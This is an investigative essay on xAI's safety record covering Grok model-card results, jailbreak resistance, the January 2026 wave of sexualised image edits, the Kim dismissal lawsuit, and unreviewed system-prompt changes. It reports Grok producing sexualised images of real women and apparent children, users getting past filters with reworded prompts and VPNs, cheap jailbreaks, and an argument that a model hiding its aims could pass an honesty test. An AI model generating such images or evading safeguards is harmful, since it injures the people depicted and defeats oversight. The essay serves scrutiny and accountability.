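The Grok 4.6 card, dated 12 August 2026, is much longer than the first ones, but it doesn't reach safety until page 28 of 41. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous question in xAI's internal biology and chemistry sets. Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9 percent in biology and 96.7 percent in chemistry. If these questions resemble the old benchmark, both models would have met a limit of 1 in 20 on them. xAI now also had nuclear and radiological results from the data company Scale AI, with 97.9 percent accuracy for both models.

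The share of jailbreak attacks that worked fell from 0.73 percent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 percent for Grok 4.6 on the standard set, but rose from 1.5 to 3.9 percent on StrongREJECT, a public test. Five days after publishing the card, SpaceXAI corrected several of its results, including those for hacking requests and honesty. The changelog lists the corrections, which is good practice, but omits the old numbers.

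In the card, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both research and weapons. Readers can't check this, because the June 2026 framework it cited has no numerical thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored three times as high as expert virologists on the virology test. xAI may have an internal limit above that score, and there could be good reasons for one.

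There is much less public evidence for Grok 4.7, released on 21 September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) has two short paragraphs on safety and no link to a model card. It reports an "entirely new safeguard stack" and two test results. Grok 4.7 let through 3.3 percent of risky hacking requests on HackerBench and scored 62.4 percent on a biology benchmark from LatchBio, an outside testing company.

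HackerBench is SpaceXAI's own test. Grok 4.6 had let through 6.9 percent of harmful requests, against 22.8 to 35.7 percent for three rival models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model tends to do well on a test written by the company that trained it, even if nobody tries to cheat, because the same people decide what counts as a harmful request in both the training and the test. The fall from 6.9 to 3.3 percent is also hard to interpret, because SpaceXAI switched from version 0.2 of the test to version 0.3 in between.

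The biology score combines how often Grok refused dangerous tasks with how often it completed routine ones. LatchBio's test includes 46 dangerous tasks disguised as ordinary research, for example with a mislabelled file. According to SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones, for an average combined score of 62.1 percent. If the 62.4 percent for Grok 4.7 is the same measure, the new safeguards made almost no difference to this score.

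Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about 41 percent of the disguised tasks, the equivalent of 19 out of 46. Refusals were perfect in the company's own biology set, where the danger was presumably easier to see, but a competent attacker would disguise a request. Failing to refuse a task isn't the same as completing it well, and no other model that LatchBio tested scored more than 50 percent on both parts.

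No later model has results yet. Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). In mid-November he spoke of a limited rollout to some users. Schock (2026) reported in *Grok 4.8* that, as of 6 December, the company had not confirmed a release date and there were no benchmarks.

### What outsiders made of it

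Publishing a framework at all put xAI ahead of some companies. Twenty companies had promised one under an agreement that began at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists xAI among the twelve that had published by December 2025.

Specialists received the August framework poorly. AI Lab Watch argued that the framework would reduce risk very little and that xAI wasn't thinking seriously about catastrophe. It mainly criticized the honesty limit, saying that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could be catastrophic, so a model could pass and still be dangerous. This seems right, since an AI that hid its aims from its developers would have every reason to answer MASK questions honestly, and a harmless model might fail because it is too willing to play a role. SpaceXAI later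 addressed the role-play problem by using a version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying. AI Lab Watch wrote that xAI had not replied to the criticism, and in December the company kept both limits unchanged.

Tests of the models themselves have produced more conflicting results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a working jailbreak for each of four models. Grok 4.5 was the least resistant. An attack that extracted harmful information in every area tested cost $58 to develop, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the methods came from public forums.

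In SpaceXAI's own test, the same model, Grok 4.5, let through only 0.73 percent of standard jailbreaks. Both results can be true, because SpaceXAI measured how often a collection of attacks worked, while FAR.AI kept looking until it found one that did. FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to mass harm, because an attacker can reuse a jailbreak once it works.

LatchBio assessed Grok 4.6 more favorably. It found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, whereas rival models relied mostly on outside filters. In one task, Grok refused to continue because a harmless cover story didn't match the attached file. LatchBio also found that the version then in service did significantly better than the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 it had tested, which suggests that the first users had a less safe model, as they did with Grok 4.

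### How much of this two or three people could do

A team of the size reported for 2025 could plausibly have done most of what Mu listed. The framework is nine pages long, and the capability tests already existed and take little effort to run once set up. The team also had unusual expertise. According to the references in the Grok 4 card, Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, co-wrote the virology test, MASK and AgentHarm, and an Alexander Pan, presumably the team's Alex Pan, co-wrote WMDP. SecureBio helped with the restricted questions, and outside testers assessed Grok's hacking ability.

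Four model cards in 89 days is a heavy load for such a group, though, particularly as Kim left partway through. Reporting tests in six languages after running them only in English is the sort of mistake that a tired team makes and a colleague with time to check would catch. Two or three people could write examples of refusals and train a filter, but they could hardly have kept searching for new jailbreaks in every version of Grok, as FAR.AI did with one, or followed up suspicious conversations among millions of users.

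They also could not have run a proper human uplift study, in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help. Such a study comes closest to measuring the danger, but it takes months, a laboratory and dozens of participants. xAI's June 2026 framework lists these studies among the methods the company may use, but the Grok 4.6 card, published six weeks later, doesn't report one.

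## Filtering images and enforcing content rules in Grok and on X

Product safety engineers at xAI and trust and safety staff at X were responsible for keeping Grok from generating images that undressed strangers. They worked in separate teams with different tools. The numerical limits in xAI's Risk Management Framework did not cover images.

### From prompt to public post

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photograph on X, and a stranger replies to it, tags @grok and asks to see her in a bikini. In early January 2026 Grok's account would often answer with the edited picture, in public, underneath her own post. Several checks could have stopped it:

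1. xAI can limit who may edit images at all. It opened the feature to every user in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).
2. Filters can scan the prompt and the photograph. A prompt filter will catch "remove her clothes" and may miss a politer wording.
3. The model can refuse.
4. A filter can inspect the finished picture. The wording of the prompt no longer matters at this point, so this check is the hardest to talk one's way around.
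5. After Grok has posted the picture, X can compare it with known illegal images or act on users' reports.

As far as public evidence shows, X's staff controlled only the last step. That step doesn't exist in Grok's app or on its website, where the user gets the picture in private, so no one else can report it. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks CSAM, found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with the app.

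Which checks were running that winter is disputed. Oregon's attorney general sued in November 2026, on the same day as Virginia's. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters on prompts and outputs, adequate testing before release, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the tricks users were sharing (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). SpaceXSI replied that its classifiers, models that sort text or images into categories, screen every prompt and check every output, but it didn't give a start date or an error rate. Both sides could be right if the company built most of this screening after January. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

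xAI publishes Grok's safety instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see when they last changed. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that the instructions were two months old during the January scandal. They prohibited CSAM but also told the model to assume good intent. That is a sensible default for written questions about subjects such as abuse law, where most people asking are students or worried parents. It makes much less sense for a request to edit a photograph of a girl to show her in underwear, because the picture does the same harm whatever the user meant.

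### Why a database of known images misses new ones

Platforms have traditionally found CSAM by matching uploads to known images. When investigators confirm that an image is illegal, they add its hash, a short code calculated from the picture, to a shared list. A platform hashes each new upload and checks the result against the list. The better hashing methods give similar codes to similar pictures, so a resized copy still matches. Matching takes little computing power and rarely flags legal images, and no employee has to look at the known image again.

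Hash matching can only find images that someone has already found and listed. One person told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's moderation filters were ill-equipped for AI-made nudity for this reason. A newly generated image can't be on any list. An edited photograph is hardly easier to match, because the original is usually an ordinary picture that nobody would have listed. Even if it were listed, the edit replaces so much of it that the new hash probably wouldn't match. Dodds reports in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that Ashley St. Clair, a former partner of Musk's, sued xAI over images that include one based on a photograph taken when she was 14.

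Each new image needs its own entry on the list, which helps to stop people sharing that image but doesn't stop anyone making another. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) describes a girl who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from one photograph of her at age 11.

To catch new images, a company needs a classifier that estimates how old the person looks and how sexual the picture is. When the pictures it looks for are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more pictures wrongly than correctly. Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X in eleven days that winter, of which perhaps 23,000 were sexualised pictures of apparent children. On the generous assumption that a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, it would catch about 22,000, miss about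 1,200 and wrongly flag about 46,000 other pictures.

If xAI runs that classifier before the picture appears, the 46,000 mistakes do little harm, because they only deny some users an image they wanted. If X runs it afterwards, reviewers must check some 68,000 pictures, more than 6,000 a day, while the illegal ones stay up. Filtering was therefore more practical on xAI's side, where X's safety staff had the least influence.

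xAI also made the filter's job harder by choosing to allow some sexual content. A company that bans all nudity can block anything that looks nude, without asking who is in the picture. Musk said that in the US, with adult settings on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". The software then has to judge whether a person is adult and whether she is imaginary. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, had warned of this in an interview with Business Insider (2025) in September 2025: without a hard line, a company ends up with more grey areas.

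When xAI finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it must also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The center said that xAI filed no reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, according to Particle.news' *xAI Workers Describe Exposure to Explicit Material and AI-Generated CSAM*, a fairly weak source because it summarizes other outlets' reporting. Oregon says in its suit that xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation from 2025 on, but that fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable because the rest lacked information that investigators needed. If those figures are right, xAI could send reports in bulk, but at least nine in ten were of little immediate use to the police.

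### What the AI tutors saw and were told to do

In spring 2025, weeks before Musk left his government post, xAI sent its human data team a waiver. Staff had to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", according to Siddiqui and colleagues, who obtained a copy. Human resources told the team in a note to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

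By the summer xAI had also relaxed its rule that staff should skip sexual material when labelling. An employee who worked on audio told the Post that the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. Some of the recordings came from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas.

Business Insider's reporters heard similar accounts that September. Of the roughly thirty current and former workers they interviewed, twelve had come across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated CSAM. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* reports that workers had to read semi-pornographic scripts aloud and transcribe explicit conversations. The transcription work was known internally as Project Rabbit, and one former employee called it "basically audio porn". People with disturbing stories are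 more likely to talk to a reporter, so these interviews can't show how common such experiences were across the whole workforce, but twelve accounts are far too many to attribute to one person's grudge.

A filter also has to learn from sorted examples, so labelling such material isn't a failing in itself. But in the Post's account, the tutors encountered this material while training Grok to take part in sexual conversations. A proposed class action goes much further, alleging that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No other evidence for that claim is public.

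The tutors could probably have warned the company early. Months before the scandal, they were reading and hearing users' requests, some of which involved children. None of the published interviews describes a way for a tutor's warning to reach someone who could change a filter.

### The warnings from X

Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams warned management, in meetings and messages, that AI-generated sexual images of children or celebrities might break the law.

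Users were already complaining that Grok would undress real women, and one such post in June 2025 got more than 27 million views. It would be odd if X's safety staff had not noticed, though some caution is warranted because former employees often remember having warned of a disaster.

The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI, a serious handicap because only xAI could retrain the model or add a filter on its output. X's staff could delete a picture or suspend a user, but users could replace a deleted picture in a few seconds. X had also long permitted adult content, so nudity alone didn't break its rules. The staff were looking for missing consent, which is much harder to see than nudity.

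Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in its 2026 assessment *Grok and @grok on X* that the @grok account, which posts publicly, followed weaker content rules than the Grok app.

### December 2025 and January 2026

In December, xAI built editing tools into X that let anyone with an account alter anyone else's photograph by replying to it. The head of product safety had announced his departure early that month. *Grok Unleashed*, by Bouchaud for the research group AI Forensics, examines 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. In 53 percent of them somebody was wearing very little, and four-fifths of those people appeared to be women.

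Musk drew far more attention to it on 31 December, when he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in a New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about fourteen times as many.

On 2 January Grok's account wrote that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) and many other news reports quoted this. But Grok was replying to a user's prompt, and a chatbot will readily write a corporate apology on request. xAI itself had announced no fixes. The next day Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it,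 KEYT reported. This threatened users but did not change the filters.

The company had little commercial reason to hurry. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just seen the highest engagement in its history, though he didn't mention the images. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December. None of this proves that anyone delayed a fix on purpose.

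### Counting the images

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse and that Musk sued in 2023. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. About 23,000 of them would appear to show children, an average of one every 41 seconds.

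CCDH's figure of 3 million is reliable for what it was counting. The 23,000 figure is less precise because it is based on only 101 cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture could widen that range.

CCDH's definition was also broad. An image counted if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, whether or not the person was real or had agreed. The total therefore includes images made for people who asked Grok for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk had done. Some later accounts present CCDH's estimate of how pictures looked as a legal finding, which CCDH did not make. For example, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images.

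In a separate count, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts over nine days, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Their estimate is lower than CCDH's, partly because they left out men and children and were deliberately cautious.

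Oregon also says that reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reports cover everything on both services, including real abuse photographs that have nothing to do with Grok. Better detection would also have raised the number.

### The restrictions, and what still got through

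X's first restriction came on 8 January, when it limited image creation through the @grok account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still undress people in pictures, and the web version of Grok still did it for free, according to Futurism. A paywall makes no sense as a content rule, because a picture is just as abusive when someone has paid to make it, though it does give the company a name and a card number for each user, which may deter some of them.

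On 14 January X announced that it had stopped @grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from creating such images where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the app after the announcement.

After the block, @grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The filter looks as if it was built in a hurry around the word "bikini". Common Sense Media tested Grok on 15 January and still found it relatively easy to get revealing deepfakes with a free account. Users were getting around the limits with less obvious wording and with virtual private networks, which disguise the user's country.

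A test one day after a change leaves little time to fix problems, and the company may have fixed much of this later. SpaceXSI says it keeps testing and adjusting its protections as abusers change tactics. But International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described such images on the platform in June. Old images can stay up after the filters improve, so the article is better evidence of how well the platform removes images than of how Grok handles new requests.

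Removal was poor in January too. Oregon's Department of Justice says nearly 30 percent of the sexualised images of children that CCDH had identified were still public on X a week or more later. CCDH's sample contained 101 such images, so about thirty were still up. CCDH, an outside group, had found them in a small sample, while X had access to every image Grok had posted.

### Musk's defence

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state. He added that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produces something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

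He has a point about legality. Most of the 3 million images showed adults in scanty clothing, and many were probably lawful to make. Even in Britain, which has strict rules, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent became an offence only on 6 February 2026, according to *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. However, sharing such an image was already a crime there, and @grok shared everything it made.

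UK law also covers more than naked images of children. It applies to intimate images of anyone under 18, including artificial ones. Musk could therefore be right that he had seen no naked children even if X hosted illegal images.

The claim about hacking is much harder to accept. "Put her in a bikini" is a plain request, and by one worker's estimate Grok had been granting about 90 percent of such requests. An adversarial prompt is one that gets around a safeguard, and for most of these images there seems to have been no safeguard. "Immediately" doesn't fit either, because X blocked the edits two weeks after the wave began and more than six months after the complaint with 27 million views.

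The company has kept to this position. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, its first such case against a user (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Prosecuting and suing abusers is reasonable, and other platforms would welcome it. But to win, xAI has to show that Grok made the images, and therefore that its own checks failed.

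### What regulators have found about the process

Large platforms in the European Union must identify the risks of their services each year and reduce them. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three reports it has published. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" because it said it had the problem under control. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The omission fits what X's former staff described, since staff who did not have to assess Grok each year would not have had to find out who at xAI was responsible for its filters. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not announced a decision by early December.

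Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open, with no findings on whether X broke the law. Ofcom did discover that accounts that had not proved their age could see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. This fault was unrelated to Grok. X fixed it at once, so somebody there could change a safety system quickly when a regulator pointed out a problem.

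British law divides responsibility much as the company did, between sharing images and creating them. Ofcom can ask whether X assessed the risk of illegal images and took them down quickly. But it said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them, because the law mostly covers what users share with one another or find by searching. Ofcom therefore had little power over the filters in Grok's app and website that could stop a picture before anyone saw it.

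## Who could stop a release or change Grok

Ofcom had little power over the filters in Grok's app, so it was up to people inside xAI to stop harmful pictures. It was also up to them to deal with most of Grok's other faults. Even skilled staff could achieve very little if their managers gave them no say.

A safety team can have four kinds of power: to get staff and computing time, to require a test, to delay a release, and to object without being fired. A team can have one of these without the others. Suppose a tester finds, the day before launch, that the next version of Grok will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Without computing time, the tester would not have found the fault. If nobody can delay the launch, the finding goes into a report the following week, after the release. And if the company fired the last person who complained, the tester may decide not to report the fault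 at all.

### From the safety team up to Musk

In the summer of 2025 the reporting line was short:

```
Elon Musk
   |
Jimmy Ba, co-founder: research and safety
   |
AI safety team: Norman Mu, Alex Pan, Devin Kim

Outside the line: Dan Hendrycks, adviser
```

Nolan is the source for Ba's double role, which ended when Ba left in February 2026. The lower link is partly a guess, because no public source names the person Mu reported to. But Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight describe Ba as Kim's supervisor and say Ba personally fired Kim while Kim was on the team.

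Kim reported directly to Musk when he joined in April 2024, which was possible because xAI had only thirty people. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead research tools and manage his own employees, and he began reporting to Ba. But he says he briefed Musk in September 2025.

Putting one person in charge of both research and safety has an advantage, because someone who controls training can order a fix, whereas a separate head of safety has to ask for one. The drawback is that when a bad test result threatens a launch, the person judging the result also wants the launch. The decision then depends heavily on that person's views. Kim alleges that in the autumn of 2024 Ba called it inevitable that "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he simply wanted to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. According to Kang, Kim repeated the first remark to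 the New York City Council in October 2026, attributing it to his boss. Both accounts come from Kim, and Ba may have been joking.

Hendrycks had influence, but nothing public suggests that he could order a test or delay a model's release. He ran the bias study with Kim, heard Kim's complaints and argued with Ba.

### The February 2026 reorganisation

On 11 February 2026, the day after Ba said he was leaving, Musk announced the new structure with four areas: Grok, coding, images and video, and Macrohard. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him telling staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration". He wrote on X that some departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

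None of the four areas was devoted to safety, so on paper whoever ran a product was responsible for its faults. Only Musk ranked above all four.

That works tolerably well for a problem confined to one product, such as Imagine's undressing pictures. Help with hacking is harder to assign, because a user could get it from the chatbot or the coding tool, and the head of coding has good reason to want a model that understands software flaws. Help with a bioweapon would come from the main model, which other products might also use. The new chart gave nobody below Musk responsibility for such problems across all products. Ba had that responsibility under the old structure, though Kim says he did nothing about them.

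Some of the unnamed "risk owners" in xAI's Risk Management Framework may have worked inside these areas. But the head of a product can overrule a risk owner who works for them, unless the risk owner can take concerns directly to Musk, and xAI has not described any arrangement for that.

### What Devin Kim alleges

*Kim v. X.AI Corp.*, a lawsuit Kim filed against xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, is the most detailed account of how these people dealt with one another. Everything said here about the dispute is his allegation unless it is attributed to someone else.

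Kim began complaining about resources in December 2024, the month he was promoted. That timing slightly favors xAI, because a company bent on punishing critics would not normally promote one, and Kim kept objecting for nine months before he lost his job. His lawyers would presumably answer that he became a threat only later, when he had findings in writing and a meeting with Musk.

In July 2025 he proposed that xAI run stronger tests of biological risk and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He discussed the proposal with Keiran Paster, who led one of the research teams. At least once, he also tried to talk to Ba about Grok helping someone develop anthrax, and Ba indicated that this was not a concern.

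The next month xAI published a model card for Grok 4 with biology tests and refusal results, which the complaint doesn't mention. Kim's proposal may have had some effect, or Mu may already have been preparing the tests. Either way, xAI did part of what Kim was asking for, which is evidence against the idea that Ba blocked everything.

Kim took his study of Grok's political and racial bias with him when he joined the AI safety team in July. He had got Paster's approval before starting it in June, because he felt he needed backing on such a sensitive topic. This suggests that a safety project at xAI depended on finding a friendly manager.

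By August he had concluded that the latest Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had first trained it. He sent a written report on this to the legal department. He also took the findings to Pan and to Guodong Zhang, the co-founder then leading model development. Ba received a copy. Later he presented the findings to Hendrycks, to other members of the safety team, to Lily Lim, then head of legal, and to Musk.

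The complaint doesn't say which groups Grok disfavoured or by how much, so outsiders can't tell whether Kim had found a serious fault or a small difference in a test. The report should still be in xAI's files, though the company may argue that it is confidential because it was sent to xAI's lawyers.

#### The dispute over Grok Code 1

Also in August 2025, Kim alleges, Ba "attempted to thwart" European safety rules during the release of Grok Code 1, presumably the model that xAI published as Grok Code Fast 1. According to Kim, Ba misrepresented aspects of the model so that xAI could avoid legally required testing, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Kim also says that Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

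The date is plausible, because the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on 2 August. Kim's lawyers don't say which test was involved, whom Ba misled, how Kim knew about it or what Musk decided. The model had a card by 26 August, so xAI did at least some testing, and any delay must have been short. According to Drew, xAI broke its own voluntary framework with this same model. If both accounts are right, Musk's intervention made xAI meet a legal requirement but not its own framework.

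It is still the only episode on record in which somebody at xAI, in this case Musk, overruled a senior colleague in favour of more testing before a release. The safety team isn't mentioned in the account.

#### The dismissal

On Friday 12 September 2025 Kim gave Musk a progress report on the bias project. At that meeting, Musk said Ba had been unable to name a single rubric for evaluating xAI's models. Kim and Hendrycks were planning to give the company's leaders a demonstration the following week.

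On Monday evening, 15 September, Ba came to Kim's desk, took him downstairs to an interview room and told him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim disputed this and phoned Hendrycks from the meeting. Hendrycks said there was no basis for dismissing Kim. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left. Someone from human resources took Kim's laptop, cut off his access and walked him out.

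Hendrycks rang Kim later that night. He said he had argued with Ba again, and that Ba kept changing his reason for the decision. Kim then wrote to Musk, asking for his job back so that he could continue the safety work. Musk did not reply.

Changing explanations are useful evidence in a case like this, because an employer with a good reason usually sticks to it. But Kim knows about Ba's later explanations only from Hendrycks, so this evidence depends on Hendrycks repeating his account under oath. Hendrycks would be a strong witness to the dismissal because he heard part of it, but he would not be neutral. The Center for AI Safety, where he has long been the leading figure, announced Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

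Even in Kim's own account, hostility to safety work is not the only possible motive for his firing. If Musk had just questioned Ba's competence in front of an engineer who reported to Ba, Ba may have been angry at Kim for going over his head, whatever the subject. Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting (becoming his to keep). A jury could accept all of these motives together, but only hostility to safety work would be much evidence of how xAI treated other people who raised concerns.

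#### What the court has to decide

Kim's retaliation claim depends on whether he had reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting violations of the law. He doesn't have to prove that Grok was dangerous. He has asked for a jury.

His lawyers cite a federal law on spreading information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. That law is hard to apply here because it covers information given to someone the provider knows is planning violence, and a chatbot company seldom knows what a particular user is planning. On bias, they rely on a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI systems. xAI could argue that "should" expresses a policy rather than a prohibition. A verdict might therefore depend on what an engineer could reasonably have believed about the law, without settling the dispute over Grok's safety.

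xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in June, and no public reply from Ba has come to light. By early December 2026 there was also no reported ruling. The companies may well have filed an answer in court that no news outlet has covered.

SpaceX faced questions about the case at the New York City Council in October. Its witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she didn't know about the dismissal or the concerns Kim had raised, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying, Kang reports. Menin's disbelief isn't evidence of a lie, and a manager in government affairs might not be involved in employment disputes. But the lawsuit had been in the national news for four months and Kim testified at the same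 hearing, so at the very least the company had sent a poorly prepared witness.

### How one employee could change Grok

Kim had been trying since December 2024 to get Grok changed through his managers. In February 2025 another employee changed it directly by adding the line that shielded Musk and Donald Trump to the system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led engineering, said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture".

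Babuschkin blamed the newcomer, but the more serious fault was that the system accepted the edit. A company with ordinary controls has a second engineer review a change before it reaches the public, so it doesn't matter much whether the first engineer has absorbed the culture.

Users caught the edit because xAI let them read Grok's instructions. xAI reversed the edit after they complained, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". He was partly right, since most people would never have known about a similar line in a secret prompt. But this check starts only after a change is live, and it depends on people outside xAI happening to read the instructions.

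The second unapproved edit, which set off the "white genocide" replies about South Africa, came on 14 May 2025. xAI said on X the next day that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time, bypassing an existing review process. One person could therefore still change Grok's prompt without review. xAI did not name the person. Many people suspected Musk, who was born in South Africa and had often posted on the same theme. No public evidence shows that he ordered the change, and Babuschkin had said that Musk was not involved in the February edit.

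In the same statement xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

These measures were sensible, and the first was unusually open for an AI company. Their first hard test came less than eight weeks later, when Grok made antisemitic posts for 16 hours in July.

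xAI said the July fault came from code that fed into the Grok account, so a rule about edits to the prompt may not have covered it. That would be a common sort of gap, in which a company guards only against the previous failure. The monitoring team is harder to excuse. If it existed by July, it was supposed to be watching even at night, yet during the sixteen hours the fault lasted, it either failed to notice that Grok was praising Hitler or could not get the account switched off.

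### Code without review and decisions in a group chat

Two former employees gave accounts to Field that make the prompt incidents look less like accidents. One said engineers would immediately "push to prod", meaning put new code straight into the live product, and that for a long time there was no human review. He did not say when this began or ended. xAI's May 2025 reference to an existing review process could still be accurate if the process covered only prompts or people routinely skipped it.

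The account doesn't rule out that xAI ran automated tests on changes that weren't reviewed. Such tests can catch crashes and many other errors before software goes live, but they check only for problems someone has specified. A colleague reading the July instructions might have asked how Grok would apply them in a thread full of extremists.

The other man said that the company made many of its release decisions in a group chat on X that included Musk and all staff. In principle, a junior tester could use the chat to tell Musk immediately that the biology results weren't back yet, without going through Ba or anyone else, which few large companies allow.

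A tester would have to challenge a launch in the chat, in front of the whole company and its owner, in the minutes before the conversation moved on, and silence would count as consent. Under a formal release process, the launch waits until named people have approved it, so a person with doubts only has to withhold a signature. Field's other source said of working at xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

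Both men spoke anonymously, and neither described a particular release that went out over a safety objection. Both were unhappy, and their recollections of how decisions were usually made don't establish that a decision in the chat ever overrode a test result.

### Whether Musk wanted more testing or fewer limits

Kim's lawyers say Musk expected xAI to follow the law and carry out appropriate safety testing, and that Ba ignored his directives. Field's second source, however, says Musk was "actively" trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI loosened its limits on sexual material during Musk's push to make Grok more popular. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told the same reporters that he often showed her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang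 for bold and unconcerned about giving offence.

All of these witnesses had reasons to be biased. St. Clair was in a custody fight with Musk when she spoke. Field's sources were disillusioned when they left the company. Kim had asked Musk for his job back, and flattering Musk does little harm to his case, because xAI can be liable for what Ba did as a manager whether or not Musk approved. The flattery may even help Kim, because if Ba was defying Musk, the company has less reason to defend Ba and more reason to settle.

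Kim's favourable account is also based on only two incidents, Grok Code 1 and the question about rubrics. His lawyers don't give the date or wording of any of Musk's directives.

Still, most of this can be true at once, because testing what Grok does is different from limiting it. An owner can want to know how Grok scores on hacking, insist on meeting a European legal duty, and also want Grok to be ruder and more willing to draw people in swimwear. The complaint describes Musk in both ways, since it also says that his stated goal was for Grok to reject anything he considered "woke".

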